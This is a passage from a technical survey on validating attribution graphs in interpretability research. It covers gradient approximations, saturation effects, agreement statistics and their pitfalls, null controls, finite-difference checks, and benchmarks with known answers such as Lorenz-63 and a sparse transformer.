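$$\Delta = \underbrace{\nabla y\cdot\delta}_{\text{gradient estimate}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. They define a reliability score as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. If the score is far below one, the estimate is probably sound. If it is near one, curvature could change the estimate's size or its sign. The score needs only one more backward pass and no intervention.

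When feature 2 is removed in the normalisation example, the gradient estimate is +0.136 and the second-order term is −0.141. The score is 1.04, which correctly indicates that the sign of the gradient estimate is unreliable. Adding the second-order term gives −0.005, still far from the true −0.566, because setting an activation of 4 to zero is too large a change for two terms of the expansion to approximate well. For such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to $1/K^2$.

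Most of the measured curvature came from the network downstream of the altered component. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So it is not enough to check that a feature sits in a linear region of its own activation function.

Saturation is the extreme case, where a function is almost flat and its gradient is close to zero however much the input matters. Attention can saturate this way. Take the head with values 2 and 0 again, but with 99% of its attention on the first position. Its output is 1.98, and the derivative with respect to the first score is 0.99 × (2 − 1.98) ≈ 0.02. If removing a feature lowers that score by 6, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.12. The weight on the first position actually drops from 99% to about 20%, and the output falls by 1.59,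 about 13 times the predicted amount.

Kramár and colleagues identify this as another major reason attribution patching misses important components, especially keys and queries. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each altered key or query and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network. In Pythia-12B, an open model, the correction accounted for most of the improvement on the task they plotted. It cannot improve an attribution graph, which has no edges through attention patterns to correct.

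The other common place for saturation is the output. If $p$ is the probability of the target token and $z_k$ are the logits, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i} = p\,(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_{\text{target}}}{\partial a_i} - \sum_{k\neq\text{target}} \frac{p_k}{1-p}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}\right).$$

The bracket is the effect on the target's logit minus a weighted average of the effects on its competitors' logits. The factor in front of it is close to zero when the model is confident, and is about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. At that probability, a feature that contributes 5 logits to the target and nothing to the competitors has a probability attribution of only 0.005. But removing it would lower the probability from 0.999 to 0.871, a fall of 0.128.

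On a single prompt, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so it does not change their order or signs. It becomes a problem when researchers rank features from several prompts together. The factor is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6, about 240 times its value at 0.999, so a ranking across two such prompts would mostly reflect the model's confidence on each.

A logit is a better target than a probability near one because its gradient lacks the factor that shrinks the probability's gradient there. But a logit can also mislead, because a feature that raises every logit equally leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The usual solution is to subtract a reference from the target's logit. The reference can be the logit of a specific alternative or the average logit, which attribution graphs use. A feature that favours "Paris" over "London" may do nothing for "Paris" over "Rome", so the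 gradient and the graph have to use the same reference for a disagreement between them to be meaningful.

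## Agreement statistics and what each can detect

A single prompt can have thousands of active features, each with one score from the graph and another from the gradient. Researchers summarize these pairs of scores with a statistic such as a correlation. The choice of statistic matters because two statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pairs.

### Where the measures come from

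Most agreement measures come from research on methods that explain a prediction by scoring the model's inputs. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had seen two such methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues therefore based their six measures on the top features, their order and their signs, and left sizes out. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same six measures and makes agreement between explanations a training objective.

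Their reason for leaving out sizes does not apply to attribution graphs. A feature's total attribution to a logit and its activation times the gradient are both measured in logits, so their sizes can be compared.

On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants with seven input features, they found that the gradient and gradient times input consistently disagreed, an early version of the problem with graphs and gradients. Later critics doubt that this kind of disagreement is a fault in either method. Koenen and Wright (2024) argue in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that gradients are not a suitable ground truth for methods that divide an output into contributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that disagreement is informative only if both methods compute the same quantity. They advise researchers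 to check first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then that both use the same reference point, and then how large the approximation errors are.

A graph and a gradient should be compared using the same logit difference, the same frozen parts and the same features at the same token positions. Positions are easy to get wrong. *DifFRACT* sums each feature's attributions over all positions to make its graphs readable, and notes that a feature then gets a small edge if it helps the target at one position and hurts it at another. The gradient has to be summed in the same way, with its signs intact.

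### Definitions

Let $x_i$ be the graph's score for feature $i$, $y_i$ the gradient's score for the same feature, and $n$ the number of features.

Sign agreement is the share of features with the same sign in both:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(x_i) = \operatorname{sign}(y_i)\big].$$

Sign agreement ignores size and order, so it would miss a transcoder whose slopes are all ten times too large. Krishna and colleagues use the same name for a stricter measure, which counts matching signs only for features in the top $k$ of both methods and divides that count by $k$. Their measure can therefore be low even when every sign agrees.

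Spearman correlation compares ranks. If $r_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Kendall correlation counts pairs of features instead. With $C$ pairs that both methods put in the same order and $D$ pairs that they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

Without ties, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the same order, which Krishna and colleagues call pairwise rank agreement. Both correlations depend only on rank, so neither changes if the graph's largest attribution is ten times too large.

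Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two methods have in common:

$$O_k = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(y)|}{k},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores. It ignores signs, the order within the top $k$, and everything below it. A graph with every sign wrong could still have an overlap of 100%.

Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs lie to a straight line:

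$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} .$$

Pearson correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores or when they are all multiplied by a positive factor. The log-log version applies the same formula to $\log|x_i|$ and $\log|y_i|$, which keeps a few huge scores from dominating. It excludes zeros and cannot detect wrong signs. It also cannot detect that a graph's scores are the squares of the correct ones, since squaring only doubles each logarithm.

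Cosine similarity is the Pearson formula without the subtraction of means:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} .$$

It ignores the overall scale. Relative error does not:

$$E = \frac{\|x-y\|}{\|y\|} .$$

If every slope in the transcoder is half the correct value, the relative error is 50%, while all the other statistics show perfect agreement. A graph that gave every feature a score of zero would have an error of 100%. Rescaling $x$ can reduce the relative error only to $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, so even a cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves an error of at least 44%.

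Features with large scores dominate both cosine similarity and relative error. Suppose one feature has a score of 10 and a hundred others have scores of 0.1. If the graph gets only the signs of those hundred wrong, the cosine similarity is still 0.98 and the relative error is only 20%, but sign agreement is 1%.

### A reversed ranking with no error

Five features have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and activations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20. Multiplying each sensitivity by its activation gives attributions of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Sign agreement between the sensitivities and attributions is 100% because all the values are positive, but the Spearman correlation is −1 because the order is reversed, even though both sets of numbers are correct.

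The reversal partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units. Dividing a feature's encoder vector, offset and threshold by a positive number and multiplying its decoder vector by the same number leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. This divides the feature's activation by that number and multiplies its sensitivity by it, so its attribution stays the same. If the numbers for the five features are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20, all five activations become 1, the sensitivities equal the attributions, and the Spearman correlation rises from −1 to +1. A ranking by sensitivity is therefore meaningful only once developers fix the scale by convention. *DifFRACT*, for instance, resets every decoder vector to length one after each training step.

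Multiplying the gradient by the activations before comparing removes this disagreement, but it can also hide a real fault. Suppose the original model's sensitivities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the reverse of the graph's. Multiplying them by the activations gives 0.1, 0.4, 1.2, 3.2 and 10, which are in the same order as the graph's attributions.

| Statistic | Correct sensitivities against correct attributions | Graph's attributions against activation × gradient, with the graph's sensitivities in reverse order |
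|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman and Kendall | −1 | +1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0% | 100% |
| Pearson | −0.999 | 0.89 |
| Log-log Pearson | −0.93 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Relative error | Not meaningful (different units) | 274% |

The relative error in the last row takes the graph's attributions as the reference. In the first comparison nothing is wrong, but most of the statistics suggest complete disagreement. In the second, the graph has the sensitivities backwards, and only the relative error clearly shows the problem. The apparent agreement comes from the activations, which both sides share.

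It is therefore best to compare both sensitivities with sensitivities and attributions with attributions. The ratio of the graph's sensitivity to the gradient's for each feature is also useful, because it doesn't depend on the activation or the scaling convention. In the second comparison the ratios are 5, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the fault is obvious.

### Chance levels

Two unrelated methods can agree on most signs. If each independently marks 90% of features positive, they agree on

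$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of them. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (S - S_c)/(1 - S_c)$, where $S_c$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With a chance level of 82%, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. For comparison, pairs of human annotators who labelled images for *DifFRACT* reached 0.71 to 0.80.

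Two random rankings of $n$ features have an expected top-$k$ overlap of $k/n$. For the top 20 of 2,000 features, chance overlap is 1%, so an overlap of 30% would be strong evidence of a relation between the rankings. Krishna and colleagues used the top 5 of 7 features on COMPAS, where chance overlap is 71%. The overlap in that case cannot fall below 60%, because any two sets of five from seven features share at least three.

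Chance levels can also create false differences between measures. On COMPAS, which has seven features, Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for top-$k$ overlap and pairwise rank agreement than for their other measures, but these two also have the highest chance levels, 71% and 50%. Their measure of how many top features hold exactly the same rank has a chance level of $1/n$ for $n$ features. That is 14% on COMPAS and 5% on German Credit, which has twenty features. They found lower values on German Credit and suggested the larger number of possible rankings as one reason.

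Pearson and rank correlations average zero when the scores are unrelated, but cosine similarity may not. For two unrelated sets of positive scores that each follow an exponential distribution, the cosine similarity is about 0.5. This matters for graph influence, which is never negative, and for any comparison of absolute values.

### Scores near zero

The sign of a score near zero is mostly noise, because rounding or a slight error in the gradient can flip it. Suppose 20 of 100 features have large scores with the right signs, and the other 80 have scores so small that their signs agree only half the time. Sign agreement is then 60%. Leaving out the 25 smallest scores raises it to about 63%, and leaving out all 80 small ones raises it to 100%.

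These figures all describe the same data, so a sign agreement is hard to interpret without its magnitude cutoff. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests explanation methods on a chaotic system with known equations, and excludes exact zeros and the smallest quarter of the remaining reference values. It would be better still to report the agreement at several cutoffs, to show whether the disagreements are confined to weak features.

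If researchers apply the cutoff only to the graph's attributions, they drop every important feature whose attribution is wrongly near zero. They can avoid this by keeping a feature when either its graph attribution or its gradient score exceeds the cutoff.

### Choices that change the result

**Signed or absolute scores.** Ranking features by signed score puts the strongest negative feature last, even when its absolute score would put it near the top. If the graph gives three features scores of 3, 1 and −2 and the gradient gives them 3, 1 and 2, the Spearman correlation is 1 for absolute scores and 0.5 for signed ones. Absolute scores can also correlate for reasons unrelated to each feature's effect, for example because both methods give larger scores on some prompts. In the study by Higgs and colleagues, families of methods whose signed scores were almost uncorrelated had correlations of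 up to 0.35 between their absolute scores. Graph influence has no sign, so researchers can only compare it with absolute scores.

Rank correlations give every feature equal weight, so the order of the many unimportant features largely determines the result. If two methods agree exactly on the order of the top 20 of 1,000 features and order the other 980 at random, the expected Spearman correlation is only 0.06. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) give an example from a film review. Most of the methods they compared highlighted roughly the same words in a sentence, yet the average Kendall correlation between the methods was 0.01. Their earlier paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), argues that without a known right answer, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

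Top-$k$ overlap avoids the problem of the long tail but requires choosing $k$, and Neely and colleagues note that no systematic way of doing this works well across models and tasks. It can also favour a different method than correlation does. In simulations by Koenen and Wright, plain gradients recovered the contributions of continuous inputs poorly, with correlations scattered around zero, but for linear effects they picked out the ten relevant features among twenty almost perfectly.

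Neither kind of statistic measures how much of the total score goes to irrelevant features. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compared attribution methods on simulated data where each feature's contribution was known. On one nonlinear task, the paper's own method and SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of features, nearly tied on Spearman correlation (0.516 and 0.511) and top-$k$ overlap (0.514 and 0.515) with the known contributions. But SHAP gave 41% of its total score to irrelevant features, compared with 24% for the paper's method.

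**Pruned and full graphs.** Pruning keeps only the features with the highest graph scores, so a comparison on the pruned set cannot detect an important feature that was wrongly scored low. Pruning also lowers correlations by narrowing the range of scores. Suppose the logarithms of the graph and gradient scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Among the 10% of features with the highest graph scores, the correlation is about 0.48, even though the relation between the scores is the same. Correlations for pruned and full graphs are therefore not comparable.

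Relative error can also measure how much pruning removes, because the remaining edges into a target no longer add up to its pre-activation. In *DifFRACT*, pruning raised the mean relative error of this sum by about 4 percentage points and cut the number of edges about tenfold.

**Ties.** Agreement should be computed only over active features. Nearly all of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt, and both methods give them an attribution of exactly zero. Including these ties can produce near-perfect agreement even when the two methods' rankings of the active features are unrelated. For example, if 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are active with positive scores, and the two methods order those 100 at random, the Spearman correlation over the whole dictionary is still above 0.999.

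Ties in only one of the two rankings have the opposite effect. In Katakam's linear task, 15 of the 20 features have a true contribution of exactly zero. A method that gives these 15 slightly different scores cannot have a Spearman correlation above 0.76 with the truth, even if it orders everything else perfectly. The best method's 0.707 should therefore be compared with a maximum of 0.76 rather than 1.

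When scores are heavy-tailed, a few large ones can dominate the Pearson correlation. If one feature has a score of 100 in both methods and 99 others have unrelated scores with a standard deviation of 1, the Pearson correlation is about 0.99, while the Spearman correlation is about 0.03. A scatter plot would show the problem, as would recomputing the Pearson correlation without that feature. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of large scores but gives tiny ones, which are mostly noise, as much weight as important ones.

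**Pooling prompts or averaging over them.** Suppose the graph scores three features 1, 2 and 3 on one prompt, where the gradient scores them 3, 2 and 1. On a second prompt, the graph's scores are 10, 20 and 30 and the gradient's are 30, 20 and 10. The Spearman correlation is −1 within each prompt, so the average is also −1. Pooling the six features gives +0.54, because both methods have larger scores on the second prompt. Differences in scale between prompts are common, especially when the target is a probability.

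Computing the statistic for each prompt and then averaging avoids this. Krishna and colleagues do the same with data points. An average can still hide a wide spread. On COMPAS, 10 of their 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple data points, so the distribution over prompts is worth reporting along with the mean.

### Null controls

A formula for the chance level assumes that unrelated scores are independent. Real scores share activations, token positions and a language model, so it is safer to measure the chance level with a control that breaks one specific connection.

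In the shuffled-features control, the researcher randomly reassigns the gradient's sensitivities among the features of the same prompt, multiplies them by the features' own activations, and recomputes the statistic. Shuffling after the multiplication would also destroy the agreement that comes from shared activations, so even attributions with unrelated sensitivities would score above the control. If the logarithms of activations and sensitivities are independent and have equal variance, two sets of attributions with the same activations but unrelated sensitivities still have a log-log correlation of 0.5, so a reported correlation of 0.6 would be barely above chance.

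To test a mismatched target token, the researcher compares the graph for the model's actual output with the gradient of an unrelated token's logit. If agreement is hardly lower than it was with the actual output's logit, it has little to do with the output the graph is supposed to explain. The unrelated token should not be a close competitor to the actual output, since many of the same features may affect both.

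Replacing each decoder vector with a random vector of the same length tests whether the feature's direction matters. This is a weak control because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.02, so almost any real feature would do better. Substituting another active feature's decoder vector is a more demanding test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more thorough control that replaces the whole network. The researcher builds a set of null models that keep the architecture but disrupt the computation under study, for example by resetting all the weights to random values. Applying the same interpretability method to each null model gives a distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis, and the real model's result should lie well outside it. For attribution graphs this would take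 a lot of compute, because each null model would need its own transcoders. Sarpong and Commey caution that a method must pass randomisation checks, but can do so and still be uninformative.

### Uncertainty

Features from the same prompt are not independent observations. They all depend on the same backward pass, features with similar decoder vectors have similar sensitivities, and one feature may be active at several neighbouring tokens. Treating them as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is.

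Suppose a study has 20 prompts with 500 features each and finds a sign agreement of 90%. If the 10,000 features were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points. If agreement on two features from the same prompt has a correlation of just 0.1, the data are worth only

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + 499 \times 0.1} \approx 196$$

independent features, and the standard error is 2.1 points. Adding more features per prompt would barely reduce it, whereas adding prompts would.

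Resampling by prompt accounts for this dependence. The researcher draws 20 prompts at random with replacement from the original 20, keeps all the features of each drawn prompt, and recomputes the statistic. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. The interval is unreliable with a handful of prompts. Prompts that are variations of one template should be drawn together, because their features are likely to behave alike.

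### Statistics for each comparison

The four comparisons between a graph and a derivative or intervention need different statistics because we should expect a different disagreement in each. In the replacement model, relative error is enough, because only a bug can raise it above rounding error. When the original MLPs can respond, researchers should compare sensitivities, leaving out the shared activations. For the full gradient, relative error measures the size of the effects the graph omits, so it has no pass mark. An intervention's predicted and measured effects are both in logits, so their sizes can be compared directly.

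| Graph compared with | Most informative statistics | Statistics that can mislead | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gradient in the replacement model | Relative error | Sign agreement, which is guaranteed | None needed |
| Frozen gradient in the original model | Relative error, cosine similarity and per-feature ratios of sensitivities | Correlations of attributions, which shared activations inflate | Shuffled sensitivities |
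| Full gradient in the original model | Relative error for each source of the gap; sign agreement at several cutoffs | Sign agreement without a cutoff | Mismatched target token |
| Finite intervention in the original model | Relative error, signed rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap | Pearson correlation when a few effects are very large | Another active feature's direction, with a change of equal size |

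## Tests where the right answer is known

The mathematics of an attribution graph determines the correct result of some tests in advance. If the edges into a feature don't add up to its pre-activation, for example, the graph is incomplete or the code has a bug. Researchers can also build small systems in which they know every contribution or feature, then check whether a method recovers them.

### Sums and outputs

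*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post, tests whether the incoming edges sum to each pre-activation in a toy cross-layer transcoder with 8 layers and 96 features per layer. The largest difference it reports anywhere in the graph is $1.11 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. This test can reveal a missing source or an omitted offset, but it can miss other bugs because the software computes each error node as whatever the transcoder leaves unexplained. If the code loads the wrong decoder vector for a feature and uses it for both the edges and the reconstruction, the error node compensates for the mistake and the sum is still correct.

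Large graphs are less exact because the software drops small edges. *DifFRACT* compares the edge sum with the pre-activation (minus its constant part) for 86 target features in an image-generating model that processes image and text in separate streams. Before pruning, the mean relative error was 7.9% for image features and 5.1% for text features, and some features had errors of almost 30%. The error could have come from the software discarding every edge smaller than 0.001 or from the model running in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. Retracing four of the targets in 32-bit arithmetic changed the error by at most 0.35 percentage points, so most of the error came from the discarded edges.

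The relative error also depends on how much the edges cancel. If the discarded edges add up to 1, the error is 2% for a pre-activation of 50 but 20% for a pre-activation of 5. Pruning can reduce the error if the edges it removes offset those already missing, so a lower error after pruning is not evidence of a better graph.

A sum can be exact and still consist largely of error nodes, so its composition is a better measure than its accuracy of how much the graph explains. In the pruned graphs of *DifFRACT*, features supplied an average of 84% of the total for text targets but only 46% for image targets, where error nodes supplied another 30%.

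A second test is whether the local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on the prompt it was built for, as the construction by Ameisen and colleagues requires. The model in *DifFRACT* produces a compressed image instead of logits, gradually removing noise over four steps. The researchers substituted the local replacement model at one step at a time, on 512 prompts, and compared the final results with the original's. The mean cosine similarity was 0.985 when they replaced the first step, 0.998 for the second, and 1.0000 for the last. They attribute the differences to rounding errors that the remaining steps amplify, which fits the higher similarity when fewer steps remain. Repeating the test in higher precision would be stronger evidence, because rounding errors would shrink by orders of magnitude while the effect of a bug would remain.

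Replacing the MLPs at every step without error terms gave a similarity of 0.78. Unlike the near-perfect figures, this one reflects the quality of the transcoders.

### Derivatives and finite differences

A gradient can be wrong even when the output is right, for instance if the code blocks the gradient at the wrong place. The standard test compares the automatic derivative with a central difference, which evaluates the function a small step $h$ to either side. PyTorch, a widely used software library, tests its own derivatives this way:

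$$f'(x) \approx \frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}.$$

For a Jacobian $J$, the equivalent is to move the input along a direction $v$ and compare the result with $Jv$.

The step size has to balance two errors. A large step includes some of the function's curvature, while a small one makes the two function values so similar that rounding dominates their difference. If $\epsilon$ is the relative rounding error, the total error is at most about

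$$\frac{h^2}{6}\,|f'''| + \frac{\epsilon\,|f|}{h},$$

which is smallest at $h = (3\epsilon|f|/|f'''|)^{1/3}$. When $f$ and its third derivative are both about 1, the best steps are as follows.

| Number format | Relative rounding error | Best step | Error at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | $4\times10^{-3}$ | 0.2 | 3% |
| Single precision (32-bit) | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.006 | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
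| Double precision (64-bit) | $1\times10^{-16}$ | $7\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-11}$ |

A central difference in bfloat16 is therefore too inaccurate to test a gradient. Single precision works only with a suitably large step. The checking function in Caffe2's *Python API* has a default step of $10^{-6}$ and a relative tolerance of $10^{-3}$, and the documentation warns that the check will probably fail below double precision. In single precision, rounding alone could produce an error of about 6% at that step, 60 times the tolerance. *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a forum discussion, recommends a step of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$.

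The size of the output matters too. In another forum discussion, *Gradients are different on single and double precision*, a user summed a loss over about 10,000 values. A step of 0.001 changed the total by only about one part in ten million, which is the limit of single precision, so the numerical gradient was meaningless. Finite differences are safer on a single logit or pre-activation than on a large sum.

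Tolerances can also hide mistakes. The function in Caffe2 combines its relative tolerance with an absolute one of $10^{-5}$. If a feature's true sensitivity is $10^{-6}$, code that wrongly returns zero will still pass the test. The relative error of the whole vector doesn't depend on units, but it can still miss an error in one small entry.

When a finite difference is used to check a frozen gradient in an attribution graph, the software must keep the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values in both runs. Otherwise, the finite difference estimates the full gradient. The step must also not push a feature across its threshold. For a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.5, a step of $10^{-6}$ to either side of the threshold gives a slope of 250,000, although the derivative just above the threshold is 1.

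Li followed most of this advice when computing Jacobians of transformer blocks in small open models. Li loaded each model in double precision and compared the Jacobian with a central difference at a step of $10^{-6}$, using three random directions at each of four token positions. The largest relative difference was $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, well within the tolerance of $10^{-5}$.

Another check narrowly failed. Li computed a single edge in two ways, once by following a change forward from the source feature and once by backpropagating from the target. The results differed by $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ of the largest value possible for vectors of those lengths, and the tolerance was $10^{-4}$. Li attributes the difference to the model's softmax, which still ran in single precision, and used neither computation for the paper's results. The difference is almost 2,000 times the rounding error of single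 precision, so if Li is right, the network greatly amplified that error. Knowing the number format is therefore not enough to set a tolerance.

A check is more convincing if it also fails when it should. Li derived a formula for converting a graph from one SAE's features to another's and tested it on artificial examples. The formula's two sides agreed to within $4 \times 10^{-16}$ when its conditions held, and differed by 42% when Li broke one of them.

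### Synthetic data with known contributions

Code that passes these checks computes the network's derivatives correctly, but those derivatives can still be wrong for the task. Benchmarks with known contributions often test the code and the network's fit to the task together.

In Katakam's simulated data, the class depended on only five or six of the 20 input features, through known formulas. For the linear task, the true contributions follow from the coefficients. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam took central differences of the true formulas with a step of $10^{-4}$ and multiplied them by the inputs.

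The reference for the nonlinear tasks is therefore gradient times input, applied to the formulas instead of the networks. The reference gives irrelevant features no score, but gradient times input on the networks gave them 46% of its total score on one task and 54% on the other. The networks had learned slopes along irrelevant features, and the method measured these correctly because it used the networks' actual gradients. The networks probably learned the slopes by memorising random errors in the training labels. They classified all the training data correctly but only about 85% of new data.

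Katakam's method reduced both shares by filtering each gradient according to the average pattern of gradients over the training data. This brings the scores closer to the formulas but may take them further from what the network computes. An attribution graph is supposed to describe the network, including its mistakes, so a method that removes those mistakes from the explanation would be a poor reference for checking the graph.

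### The Lorenz-63 system

A further problem with such benchmarks is that they grade every method against the same answer, although sensitivities and contributions are different quantities. Higgs and colleagues constructed a separate reference for each kind of method. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection in a fluid whose state has three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

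The state moves around two lobes and switches between them at irregular times. On a lobe, small changes to the state usually have little effect on where it goes next. Near the centre, a small change in $x$ or $y$ can send it to the other lobe.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its predictions on unseen data accounted for 99.99% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.9999). They then derived three references from the equations, without using the network: sensitivity, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Each was computed from the derivatives of the true forecast.

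They compared these references with seven methods applied to the network: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and three variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output backwards through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution. Shapley values average the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the other inputs.

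Across 500 states, the methods formed three groups based on their correlations: the plain gradient, gradient times input and the methods similar to it, and the two methods with an explicit baseline. Each reference correlated most strongly with the methods it was designed to match. The LRP variant that passes on only positive contributions fit its group less closely, with a signed correlation with gradient times input of 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the other two variants.

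Correlations between sensitivities and gradient-times-input attributions ranged from −0.08 to 0.02 when signs were kept, but reached 0.35 for absolute values. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families differ most in the direction of influence.

That conclusion does not apply to transcoder features. In the Lorenz system, multiplying a sensitivity by the input often reverses its sign. A sensitivity of 2 becomes an attribution of 6 at $x = 3$ and −6 at $x = -3$. The equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so over a long run each state and its mirror image are equally common. For each output's dependence on $x$ or $y$, the contributions from mirror images cancel exactly, so the signed correlation between the true sensitivity and the matching attribution is zero.

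Feature activations are never negative, so they cannot cause this cancellation. Suppose a set of features has sensitivities $w$ that average zero and are independent of the activations $a$. The correlation between sensitivity and attribution is then

$$\operatorname{corr}(w,\,aw) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}} .$$

This is zero if $a$ is positive and negative equally often and equally strongly, as $x$ and $y$ are in Lorenz-63. It is 0.71 if the activations are exponentially distributed and 1 if they are all equal. A near-zero signed correlation between a transcoder graph's attributions and its own sensitivities would therefore be surprising, although it is expected on Lorenz-63.

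### Matched and mismatched scores

Higgs and colleagues then scored each method against all three references on four metrics: sign agreement, the rank correlation of the three inputs at each state, dominant-variable accuracy (how often the method identified the most influential input), and magnitude correlation (the Pearson correlation of absolute values across all states together).

Each family scored highest against its own reference, by a margin that depended on the metric. Sign agreement was 0.90 to 1.00 for matched references and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones. The researchers argue that the mismatched scores were high because the equations fix the sign of each derivative in all three references. Magnitude correlation separated the families much better, at 0.86 to 0.99 for matched references and 0.19 to 0.33 for mismatched ones. The matched range excludes the LRP variant that ignores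 negative contributions.

The other two metrics are coarse with only three inputs. A random guess identifies the dominant input a third of the time, and a rank correlation without ties can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Both metrics would separate good methods from bad ones more finely on an attribution graph, which has thousands of features.

The mismatched magnitude scores were this low even though the methods had access to an accurate network and its exact gradients. Comparing a graph's attributions with raw gradients can produce low scores in the same way.

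### Good predictions with the wrong slopes

Explanations could be least accurate where the forecasts were best. For each state, Higgs and colleagues measured how unequally the true system stretches small changes in different directions. The stretching is more unequal near the centre than on the lobes. As it became more unequal, six of the seven methods became more accurate against their matched references (rank correlations with error between −0.46 and −0.80), while the network's forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23).

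Automatic differentiation gives the network's slopes correctly, so for the plain gradient, the disagreement can only come from the network. On the lobes, changes to the state grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are somewhat wrong. Near the centre, small changes grow quickly, and a network has to learn their main direction to forecast at all.

Part of the trend may come from the error measure, which was one minus the cosine similarity between the method's scores and the reference. The network can reach a high similarity by getting one direction right if that direction dominates the true Jacobian, but it has to get all the important directions right if several matter about equally. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that a network can have accurate outputs and wrong slopes than that slopes are generally worse in stable regions.

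A transcoder could have the same problem, since its training loss does not compare derivatives either. The Lorenz network fitted its outputs much more closely than language-model transcoders do, but the close fit did not guarantee correct derivatives everywhere.

### A language model with known features

The Lorenz test involves no learned features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which the features are known in advance. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to the output:

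$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} (k_i^{\top}x)\,v_i .$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of contributing neurons, $k_i$ is the vector that determines how active neuron $i$ is, and $v_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds to the output. The vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ correspond to a transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors.

Forcing so few neurons to be active made them easier to interpret. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, describe 100 neurons and then use each description to predict which new texts would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50% by chance.

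They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the true number of features and the true number active at once. For each true output vector, they found the most similar learned vector and averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. Random vectors would score about 0.24, because the best match among 8,192 vectors is always somewhat similar. The transcoder also had a lower normalised squared error for the layer's output, 0.01 against 0.038.

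The SAE did worse even though it had the easier task, since its input is the output it has to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reconstruct outputs well with directions that the MLP doesn't use, while a transcoder has to imitate the computation. The transcoder had exactly the same form as the layer it was copying, which may have given it an advantage, so they repeated the comparison with 4 or 16 active features and with two other kinds of sparsity, using three random seeds each time. The transcoder still did better on every measure, and its score for the output vectors was at least 1.5 times the SAE's.

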